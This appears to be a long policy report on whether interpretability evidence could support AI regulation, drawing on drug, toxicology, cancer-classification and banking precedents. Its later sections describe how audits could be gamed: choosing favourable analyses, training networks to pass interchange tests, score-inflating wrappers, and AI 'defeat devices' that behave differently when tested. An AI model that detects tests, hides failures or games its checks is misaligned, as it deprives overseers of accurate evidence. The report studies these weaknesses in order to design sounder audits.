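After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Clinician's *Final Report CAST Study*, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early and later stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug.

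*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, which had a similar result. Among patients with recordings in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But by then 9 of the 48 patients given lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The patients who died had no recordings, so the comparison left out the worst outcomes. The trial's investigators nevertheless called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", which was consistent with the recordings.

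Philosophers of medicine disagree about what CAST shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes it as the standard example of why doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence, a reading it attributes to Howick. It also gives Holman's reply that the case shows massive bias from industry sponsorship and does not justify a general preference for statistics. Holman has a point, because safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in patients with heart disease. Doctors had evidence of both a harmful and a helpful mechanism, and the argument for the drugs relied on the helpful one.

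### What validating a surrogate requires

The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Correlation with that outcome is not enough to make a surrogate valid. The extra beats correlated with death, but the drugs still raised mortality.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition in 1989. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true outcome. Besides requiring that the treatment affects both *S* and *T*, and that *S* predicts *T*, Prentice required that

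P(*T* given *S* and *Z*) = P(*T* given *S*)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. This condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose suppressing the extra heartbeats saved two patients in every 100. Since deaths rose by 4.8 per 100 overall, the drugs must have killed nearly seven in every 100 in other ways.

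A single trial can rarely establish Prentice's condition, so statisticians also compare many trials. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *a*ᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, *b*ᵢ, and then fit a line:

*b*ᵢ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*a*ᵢ + error

A good surrogate has points close to the line and a *β*₀ near zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. Blood pressure does fairly well on this test because several types of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. Even then, a new type of drug might do harm through a mechanism that the earlier types lacked.

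A measurement inside an AI model is also a surrogate if a regulator uses it to predict behaviour after release. To validate a deception probe in this way, researchers would retrain many models by different methods and record how much each method changed the probe's reading and the rate of deception. They would have to measure deception independently of the probe. A high AUROC on a fixed set of models is more like the original correlation between extra beats and death.

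US law also allows the FDA to approve some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company generally has to run another trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails. An AI regulator could issue conditional approvals in the same way, but only for properties that somebody can check after release.

### Predicting toxicity from chemical structure

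Toxicologists often estimate a chemical's effects from its structure because they cannot test every chemical on animals. They call the models that do this QSARs, for quantitative structure–activity relationships. A simple one for fish is

log(1/LC₅₀) = *a* × log *K*ₒw + *b*

LC₅₀ is the concentration that kills half the fish, and *K*ₒw measures how much better the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from chemicals whose toxicity they have already measured.

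In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
5. "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible"

For the fish model, the endpoint might be death within 96 hours, and the equation is the algorithm. The mechanistic interpretation is that oily chemicals accumulate in cell membranes and disrupt them. This explanation also helps define the domain, since a chemical that reacts directly with proteins could be far more toxic than the equation predicts. A toxicologist who knows the mechanism can exclude such chemicals before the model makes a wrong prediction about one.

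Only the fifth principle is qualified by "if possible". Under the OECD's guidance, a model without a mechanistic interpretation may still be useful to regulators. The principles thus treat mechanism as a welcome addition to a model whose predictive performance can be measured. Using interchange accuracy as a pass mark would give mechanistic evidence a much larger role, while the first four principles are still largely unmet. For example, the algorithm is ambiguous until the regulator has fixed the class of alignment maps.

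### Mechanism in cancer classification

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, gives mechanism more weight. It classifies chemicals and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, without estimating how large the risk is. Under its 2019 rules, the Preamble to the IARC Monographs, it combines evidence from studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and studies of mechanism.

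The mechanistic evidence mostly concerns ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. The main routes by which strong evidence of these characteristics can change a classification are:

| Group | How mechanistic evidence can support it |
| --- | --- |
| 1: carcinogenic to humans | Strong evidence in exposed people, together with sufficient evidence of cancer in animals |
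| 2A: probably carcinogenic | Strong evidence that includes human cells or tissues, together with either limited evidence of cancer in people or sufficient evidence in animals |
| 2B: possibly carcinogenic | Strong evidence alone |
| 3: not classifiable | Strong evidence that the mechanism behind the animal tumours does not operate in people, if the human evidence is inadequate |

In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified PFOA, an industrial chemical once used to make non-stick coatings, as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), although the evidence of cancer in people was limited. It relied on animal studies and on strong mechanistic evidence in people exposed to the chemical. It classified a related chemical, PFOS, as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B), mainly on mechanistic grounds. Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. In 1999 IARC moved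 the sweetener saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 (not classifiable) because it caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that depends on the composition of rat urine, which IARC judged not relevant to humans.

The key characteristics came from a review of agents that IARC already considered human carcinogens. That review provided many positive cases, but there was much less information about how often harmless chemicals show the same characteristics. Critics, including scientists at the American Chemistry Council (an industry body), have argued that the characteristics do not distinguish carcinogens well from other chemicals. AuditBench has the same gap because it includes no harmless models.

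IARC is also cautious about concluding that an agent does not cause cancer. Its older rules had a Group 4 for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, but IARC only ever put one chemical there, and the 2019 rules dropped the group. Under the current rules, mechanistic evidence can justify discounting a tumour in rats, but no amount of it can get a chemical classified as non-carcinogenic.

### Ion channels and heart-cell models

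The closest precedent for testing a mechanistic model against known cases involves torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal arrhythmia. Some drugs can trigger it, including the former allergy treatment terfenadine. Most of these drugs block hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells and helps them recover between beats. Blocking it delays that recovery, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram.

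In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, adopted two guidelines based on this mechanism. S7B covers laboratory and animal tests, and E14 covers QT measurements in people. Together they catch most dangerous drugs but also flag some safe ones. A developer who looked only at hERG might have abandoned verapamil, a blood-pressure drug that blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect.

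The Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), a project of the FDA and other organisations, tried to include these offsetting effects. Its computer method works in four steps:

1. Measure how strongly the drug blocks several channels at different concentrations.
2. Enter the measurements into a computer model of a human heart cell and simulate its beats, at up to four times the usual peak concentration in a patient's blood.
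3. Add up the net electric charge that six currents carry during one beat. A lower total means a higher risk.
4. Compare the total with two thresholds that separate low, intermediate and high risk.

An expert panel had sorted 28 existing drugs into these three categories, largely from their record in patients. The researchers used 12 of the drugs to calibrate the model and choose the thresholds, then applied both, unchanged, to the other 16. In 2019 FDA researchers reported that the model met all the performance criteria they had set in advance, on two separate sets of channel measurements.

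In a companion study, ten laboratories tested the same 28 drugs on heart cells grown from human stem cells, without knowing which drug was which. The tests separated the risk categories with an AUROC of about 0.8, and the choice of laboratory made little difference. Mahale's results with GPT-2 small suggest that ten analysts searching one language model for a circuit might not agree as well.

The validation set had only 16 drugs, 11 of them in the intermediate or high categories. Even if a model missed none of those 11, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. This may help explain why regulators gave the new models a limited role. In 2022 ICH published questions and answers on E14 and S7B. If a drug shows no effect in both a hERG test and an animal QT study, the company can sometimes combine those results with ordinary clinical QT data instead of running a dedicated human study.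 The computer and stem-cell models can help interpret results as follow-up evidence. Companies that use them are expected to define the endpoint and scope, set criteria in advance, disclose the algorithm and account for uncertainty, which is close to the OECD's list.

### Treatments for a handful of patients

Some genetic mutations are so rare that nobody could recruit enough patients for a large trial. In February 2026 the FDA announced draft guidance for treatments that target such mutations, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The guidance mainly discusses gene editing and RNA-based therapies, and it applies where only a limited number of patients can provide clinical evidence.

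Evidence of mechanism still does not replace the clinical study. According to Becaris Publishing's *FDA proposes plausible mechanism framework*, a company can show effectiveness with one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, which may be mechanistic. The FDA also recommends establishing a baseline by observing patients before treatment begins.

*FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains two of the conditions. The company has to confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target. The FDA must also be able to tell that the treatment caused the improvement, which requires good records of how the disease develops in untreated patients. The firm expects many rare diseases to fall outside the framework for now because those records do not exist.

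Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups object to this. They want treatments that slow a disease to qualify, as well as those with dramatic effects. But a modest slowing is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, even when the company has proved that it corrected the mutation. An auditor could face the same difficulty after a developer edits a model to remove a harmful capability. A probe might confirm the edit, but to show that the edit made a difference, the auditor would still need to know how the unedited model behaved and how much that behaviour varied.

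### The FDA's framework for AI models

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI models whose outputs support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs or draft paperwork. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question and any other evidence the company will rely on.

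Next comes model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The company should rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| Use of the AI model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
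| Decide, with no other evidence, which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | High | High | High |
| Check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, while staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |

The remaining steps are to plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. A higher-risk model needs stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation. If a model is hard to understand, the FDA wants the company to describe how it developed the model, including the architecture, the data and why it chose that approach. A circuit or an interchange score could supplement this description, but the FDA does not ask for either in the draft.

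In an AI audit, the framework rates the same probe differently depending on how it is used. If an auditor uses a deception probe to choose transcripts for people to read in addition to a random sample, the probe's influence is low. If a clean reading from the probe is the only ground for certifying that a model has no hidden objective, its influence is high. Since an error may have severe consequences in both cases, the auditor can lower the model risk only by adding independent evidence. The vial manufacturer can do this easily by measuring the volume directly, but nobody has an equally direct way to check for a hidden objective.

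The draft is still not final. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers 2026 up to 20 October, lists no final version. Several officials who led the agency's work on AI have left, including its commissioner and chief AI officer. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide effort.

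However, companies already have a final guideline built on nearly the same framework. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the EU on 23 July, and the FDA published its own edition in June. It covers machine learning and mechanistic models of how drugs move through and act on the body. Both types need evaluation in proportion to model risk, so a model isn't exempt because it is based on biology. The guideline warns about overfitting in machine learning and gaps in knowledge in mechanistic models.

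M15 recommends that companies set their technical criteria in a written plan before they access the data or run the analysis, and justify any later changes. Regulators should be able to review the data and code. M15 also encourages testing on independent data, which can be essential for some uses. Companies also rate "model impact", which is how far their approach departs from what regulators normally expect. An interchange score submitted as the main evidence for an AI model would rate high, since no regulator has a standard for it.

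### What AI interpretability lacks

In each of these cases, regulators could compare the mechanism with something they already knew:

| Case | What mechanism can do | What regulators can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical-structure models | Explain predictions and show where they stop applying | Chemicals with measured toxicity |
| IARC classification | Raise or lower a classification | Agents known to cause cancer in people |
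| CiPA models | Help to interpret a drug's effect on the heart | 28 drugs with a record in patients |
| Plausible mechanism framework (draft) | Support a small clinical study | The course of the disease in untreated patients |

Interpretability researchers could adopt some of these practices now. They could commit to an alignment map and a pass mark before seeing the test data, as the CiPA researchers did with their model. They could also send the same network to ten laboratories and agree on what every study must report. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, a minimum reporting standard for experiments that measure gene activity, and to GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

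Reference cases are harder to get. The CiPA panel could sort its drugs because doctors had prescribed them for years and some patients had died. There is no comparable set of AI models in which investigators have confirmed a hidden objective that nobody planted. Models with planted properties are the obvious substitute, if researchers can show that a method's results on them carry over to natural cases.

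*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid much of this difficulty: approve specific uses of AI on the basis of independent checks, monitoring and the power to withdraw approval, with mechanistic evidence as one input among several. The paper notes that hospitals authorise surgeons using exams, supervised practice and results, without a theory of how surgeons think. This is reasonable where failures come to light. But the paper also cites a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study of performance after release. Even in medicine, the monitoring that would make mechanistic evidence less necessary is often missing, and it would do little to expose a model that hides its failures.

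Reference cases also go out of date faster in AI. The developers of the CiPA model calibrated it on old drugs and can apply it to new ones because the human heart has stayed the same. Even so, results from one group of patients may not apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST findings from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions. When an auditor calibrates a probe on one AI model and applies it to its successor, the model itself has changed, as if the heart had changed along with the drug. Each new model may therefore need its own reference cases, which the auditor would have to build before the developer wants to release the model.

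## How developers could game a mechanistic criterion

If approval depended on a score such as interchange accuracy, developers would have a reason to raise the score even without improving the model. They could choose the analysis that gives the result they want, train the model to score well, or disclose only the findings that help their case. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to optimise it. Interchange scores can also be misleadingly high when nobody is trying to cheat, which makes deliberate gaming harder to prove.

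### Choosing the analysis

The usable specifications in Mahale's study led to nine different statements about one small model doing one task. If circuit size is ignored, 47.9% of the specifications place the behaviour in the early layers, 43.6% in the late and 8.5% in the middle. A provider could therefore find at least 640 analyses to support whichever location it preferred. Since every setting is defensible, an inspector who saw only the filed analysis would find nothing improper in it.

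A provider that tried usable specifications at random would need only 34 tries for a 95% chance of finding one that pointed to the middle layers.

Repeated testing can push a score over a threshold in the same way. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a network's true interchange accuracy is 88%. On a random sample of 1,000 swaps, the network would pass about 3% of the time. If the provider ran 20 such samples and filed only the best, the network would pass about 45% of the time.

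### Training a network to match an algorithm

A developer can also change the network until it passes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a legitimate method that does this, interchange intervention training (IIT). It reverses distributed alignment search by fixing the alignment map and adjusting the network's weights:

1. Choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables to particular neurons.
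2. Pick a base input and a source input, and make the same swap in the algorithm and the network.
3. Compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference, then repeat with other pairs.

If the error falls to zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues show the effect on a network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold

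*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1. It answers all four possible inputs correctly. But if a researcher takes *h*₁ from the input (1, 0) and *h*₂ from (0, 1), the sum is 0.95 and the output is false, although the algorithm predicts true. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100% by changing the weights slightly, and the network still gave the same answer to every ordinary input.

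Such a rise may mean that the network now really has the structure. Geiger and colleagues' experiment with pictures of four handwritten digits supports this interpretation. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the correct answer, and the test pictures contained combinations that the researchers had removed from the training data. A network with ordinary training got none of the test pictures right, while one trained with IIT got 93.9% right. The IIT network's interchange accuracy on the test data was 94.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary network. A network that had merely memorised the training swaps would not have done so well on the new pictures.

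This success depended on also swapping values between different positions in the picture. Without those swaps, the network scored 99.5% on the training data but only 16.9% on the test data, and it got almost none of the new pictures right. A provider could have made this network look excellent by reporting only the training score.

The score can also improve while important computation happens outside the part being tested. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used interchange intervention training (IIT) to train small networks to 100% interchange accuracy on validation data. Components outside the stated circuit still affected the output, because IIT never swaps their activations.

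A simplified version of their example is a network that should compute 3*x* + 2. The circuit contains one component, which holds *x*. A later component, outside the circuit, doubles that value, and the network outputs *x* + 2*x* + 2. If a researcher changes the first component's value from 1 to 4, the later component changes to 8 and the output is 14, which is the correct result for *x* = 4. If the researcher changes only the later component, from 2 to 8, the output is 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 instead of 5. The network passes the interchange test even though a component outside the circuit contributes the 2*x* term.

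Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second measure, strict interchange accuracy, which requires that swapping a component outside the circuit leave the output unchanged. They trained networks to score 100% on both measures, usually in one to eight hours on a single GPU, though these networks were tiny and most performed only one simple task.

Even the strict version covers only inputs from the task. A network could follow the declared algorithm on all of them and use other components on inputs nobody tested. Those are the inputs that matter to a regulator worried about a hidden objective that appears only in rare situations. Developers can also train models in ways that weaken internal monitors.

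### Raising the score of an unchanged explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised explanation scores without changing the explanations. The explanations in question highlight the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. One measure of their quality is

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

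Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after someone deletes the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3. Sufficiency, which Mahale also used for circuits, is tested here by giving the model only the highlighted words.

Texts with some or most of their words missing are easy to tell from ordinary ones. Hsia and colleagues added a wrapper to the model, which they designed to recognise these incomplete texts and report whatever confidence would improve the score. The test-set predictions and highlighted words stayed the same. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews for three published methods of choosing which words to highlight, and for a random choice.

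| How the words were chosen | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method did without it. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.03 to 0.73.

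These experiments concern words in a text, so the numbers do not apply to circuits. But interchange interventions also test a network in unusual states, so a good score might be weak evidence of how the network works in normal use.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that behaved differently during emissions tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers could not design a diesel engine that both met stricter limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official test from its published driving pattern. The cars met the limit during the test but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

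Volkswagen also misled regulators by selecting the evidence it gave them. In March 2014, West Virginia University published road tests that revealed the difference between Volkswagen cars' emissions in the lab and on the road. Employees then followed a strategy of disclosing as little as possible, according to the court documents. For more than 18 months, they gave regulators data and presentations that blamed the difference on innocent technical problems.

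US law calls such software a defeat device, and *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI models. By its definition, a model has a defeat device if some input feature separates tests from normal use, the model's behaviour changes with that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the test result. In Ferrara's terms, a defeat device meets the stated criterion, such as a benchmark score, but defeats the intended one, which is an accurate measurement of the underlying property. Ferrara argues that training can produce a defeat device even if no developer meant to build one.

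Undisclosed differences between the tested and released versions can have the same effect. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama-4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' comparisons of models, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and it changed the rules. An auditor could prevent this problem with little effort by checking that the released weights match the tested ones.

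### Banks that underreported risk

Volkswagen's fraud was deliberate and unusually clear, but evidence from banking shows that milder bias can be widespread among firms whose models regulators have approved.

From 2007, the Basel II rules let German banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate meant that the bank needed less capital. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. As a result, one bank's estimate for a firm could affect its capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same firm did not yet do so. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this difference to compare estimates for the same firm in the same year.

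The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower, which reduced those requirements by 12.5–17.5%. If the calculation had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital across all loans under the new system. The banks nevertheless charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk.

The bias was larger in new loans. For loans issued in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans issued in the year before. Banks do not seem to have marked down the estimates for existing borrowers, since Behn and colleagues found no significant change when a loan moved to the new system. The bias was also stronger where the rules gave banks more discretion, and in banks that were short of capital. Behn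 and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, though they accept that other interpretations are possible. An auditor should still worry about any criterion that leaves the provider many choices.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in the United States by studying loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk on the same loans, especially large, risky and opaque ones. In a working-paper version, Plosser and Santos put the difference in estimated default probability at up to one percentage point for a bank's portfolio. That could raise the Tier 1 capital ratio, a measure of a bank's ability to absorb losses, by as much as 33% for a typical loan portfolio.

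Even with backtesting, banks have underreported their trading risk. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes research by Begley and colleagues on large global banks before, during and after the financial crisis. They found that underreporting was worse when the financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

### Auditor-chosen tests

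If the auditor picks the method, layers, alignment map and inputs, the provider can't search for a favourable analysis. To do this, the auditor needs access to the model's internals, enough computing power and staff who know the methods. Seth and Sankarapu argue that pressure to release quickly, competition between countries and the appeal of easy measurements push governance towards simpler checks, so regulators may be reluctant to pay for such an audit.

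The auditor's choice of setting could also be arbitrary. Mahale proposes that the provider instead declare every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. The provider would also report how many of the resulting analyses agree and how many it discarded. The regulator then doesn't have to decide which setting is correct.

But a provider that writes the list can fill it with settings that help its case. Suppose five of ten analyses support the provider's statement. If the provider adds 15 near-copies of those five, 20 of 25 analyses support the statement, which meets the 80% that Mahale's loosest tolerance requires. The auditor or a standards body should therefore write the list and update it as methods change.

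### Undisclosed test data

Hiding the test data makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test. The effect can be large, as with the digit network that failed on new swaps. Volkswagen's software also relied on a published test pattern.

The data must stay hidden, however, and developers can learn something about it from each reported score. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) studies rewards based only on a fixed, sealed data set. It gives a limit on how far measured progress can exceed true improvement, but also demonstrates an attack that exploits repeated score feedback. An auditor would have to limit the number of attempts or build new data for later ones. New data is expensive if each test needs expert labels, and honest developers would get less help finding out what went wrong.

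Hiding the evaluation tool may not be enough if the developer can rebuild it. Hsia and colleagues examined a benchmark that uses a separate model to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. They trained approximations of that model using the same data and a simple published recipe, then used them to produce encoded explanations. The benchmark failed to detect these explanations once they were at least 50 words or word fragments long.

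Hidden test data doesn't help much against a model that recognises tests in general. The auditor would need inputs that closely resemble normal use, but using real users' data may raise privacy problems.

### Pre-registration

A provider that must file its method, data and pass mark in advance can't change them after seeing a bad result. If the register also requires a report on every planned analysis, the provider can't quietly drop the unfavourable ones. Mahale's registration included the decision rules and a dated record of any changes.

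Unlike an outside researcher, a developer has the model from the start, so it could run hundreds of analyses privately, register the one that worked, and then run it again. Registration is more credible if it happens before the final model exists, or if the auditor supplies the test data afterwards. Neither option prevents a developer from training the model to pass the registered test.

Registration can also commit everyone to a poor test. Mahale had planned to check whether the statements disagreed more than the circuits' answers did. The combined data passed, with a gap of 33 percentage points against a threshold of 10, but six of the ten circuit sizes failed when examined separately. Mahale reported both results. A regulator bound by the registered test alone would have to accept the misleading combined result, so the rules need some way to correct a bad plan without letting providers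 choose the replacement.

### Independent lines of evidence

The most useful evidence against Volkswagen came from the university's road tests, which measured the same pollutant as the official test but under different conditions. The software had not been built to pass these road tests. In Behn and colleagues' study, interest rates provided similar evidence because banks set them to make money, not to satisfy the supervisor.

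An auditor could combine interchange accuracy with behavioural tests, probes and a comparison with an earlier version of the model. A developer would find it harder to shape a model that passed all of these, but the checks have to fail in different ways. A gamed model with a 30% chance of passing each of three checks has only a 2.7% chance of passing them all if the checks are independent, but still a 30% chance if they all have the same weakness.

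*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of a check that was too similar to the measure it was supposed to monitor. Researchers trained a model on legal tasks with a reward based on surface features of the writing, and used a separate metric to diagnose gaming of that reward. After training, the metric was near 0.99 for nearly every answer, although almost all the answers were wrong, so it could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

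A second test is also no longer an independent check once developers train on it. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks to pass both the ordinary and the strict interchange tests. When they replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, as expected, but when they used zeros, components outside the circuit did too. This could mean that the stated circuits were not entirely correct or, as many researchers would suspect, that the zeros gave an unreliable result. An auditor who adds more methods will spend more time resolving disagreements like this.

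### A ban on training against the measure

Regulators could forbid developers from training a model on the measure that will decide its approval. This ban would prevent the most direct way of shaping a model to pass, but it would also rule out IIT, which can make a network more reliable and easier to understand.

Researchers have already applied IIT to practical problems. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to build medical knowledge into models for patients with type 1 diabetes. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a separate model that explains an existing classifier's decisions without changing the classifier's weights. A ban would have to specify whether it covered such explainers.

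Hsia and colleagues also object to treating all optimisation as cheating. They think a good benchmark is meant to encourage people to improve on it within the rules. This argument is strong for research benchmarks, where a bad measure mostly wastes effort, but weaker for audits, where a bad measure can lead to the approval of a dangerous model.

A ban on training on the measure would be hard to enforce. The auditor would need training records, and a developer could get much the same effect by making 50 versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score. A more practical rule would let developers use interchange intervention training (IIT) if they declare it, but the auditor would then give the resulting interchange score little weight. Approval would have to depend on tests the developer had not used to train the model or choose between versions.

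### Penalties

Penalties can discourage all three kinds of gaming, and they are the main defence against selective disclosure, because the other remedies cannot reveal an analysis that the auditor does not know about. A firm that considers only money will be deterred if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain from cheating

If a developer expects to gain $1 billion from approval and has a 5% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter cheating. Fortune (2017) reported that Volkswagen had agreed to spend up to $25 billion in the United States, including compensation and offers to buy back cars. The prospect of large penalties had not stopped the company from installing the software, starting with the 2009 model year, and regulators did not accuse it until 2015.

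Better detection therefore matters at least as much as larger fines. The US Environmental Protection Agency added screening for defeat devices to its checks in September 2015, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test cars on the road with portable equipment.

Bank regulators have had trouble setting effective penalties even with regular data on losses. Sizova (2022) collected data on changes to banks' risk models in *Banks' Next Top Model* and found that actual penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve the models and did not deter misreporting.

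Penalising a developer for choosing a favourable analysis would be harder still. If every setting is defensible, a regulator may be unable to prove that the choice was dishonest. Requiring developers to log every analysis would help, because deleting or hiding an entry is easier to prove than a biased choice. But a developer that must disclose every bad result has a reason not to look for any, so the regulator would have to specify which analyses the developer must run.

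## Proposed standards for accepting mechanistic evidence

If regulators specify which internal analyses a developer must run, they also have to say which results are good enough. Seth and Sankarapu make the most specific proposal, requiring three internal measurements, each with a minimum score. Other researchers would require agreement between analyses, open review or formal proof. Some think permission to deploy a model should not depend on its internals.

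### The audit gap in 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu base their proposal on a survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. By their count, 17 are recent instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including California's vetoed SB 1047, are there for comparison. They rate each one by whether an independent evaluator could check the claims it covers. Green means the evaluator could check them with the access evaluators already get. Amber means the evaluator would need structured access, or extra access under contract and in a secure setting. Red means evaluators do not currently have the necessary access at any scale.

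Sixteen instruments are rated amber. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and SB 1047 are rated red. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is partly green, because it mostly covers properties that behavioural tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. A UN resolution has no rating.

The ratings are not entirely consistent. Seth and Sankarapu list the same type of access, behavioural tests plus documentation, for SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act, yet they rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. For SB 53, they seem to have asked what it would take to verify a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, which is more than the law requires anyone to show. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text, and they concede that some lawmakers may have deliberately required only documented processes. The survey supports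 their general point that many rules cover properties nobody can currently verify, but the exact counts deserve less weight.

### A pilot with three measurements

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with six parts:

1. The developer claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, and the evaluator can check this on test data that the evaluator controls.
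2. The developer supplies ordinary test results along with a probe, an activation-patching result and a before-and-after-training comparison.
3. The evaluator or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The developer and evaluator may agree on stricter ones but not looser ones.
4. The evaluator repeats the measurements in a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps the model's weights sealed.
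5. Both sides fix the computing budget beforehand, for example one day on a single high-end AI chip.
6. The evaluator publishes the outcome even if the results do not hold up.

Their example claim is that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The probe must predict whether a prompt calls for a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The patching result must identify components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The comparison must show that the probe's signal or the circuit emerged during safety training, and any difference above zero is enough.

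The 0.95 threshold is based on the original results for the deception probe, which later failed on other kinds of lies. A request for a biological weapon is probably much easier to recognise than deception because the wording often reveals it, so 0.95 may be too lenient here.

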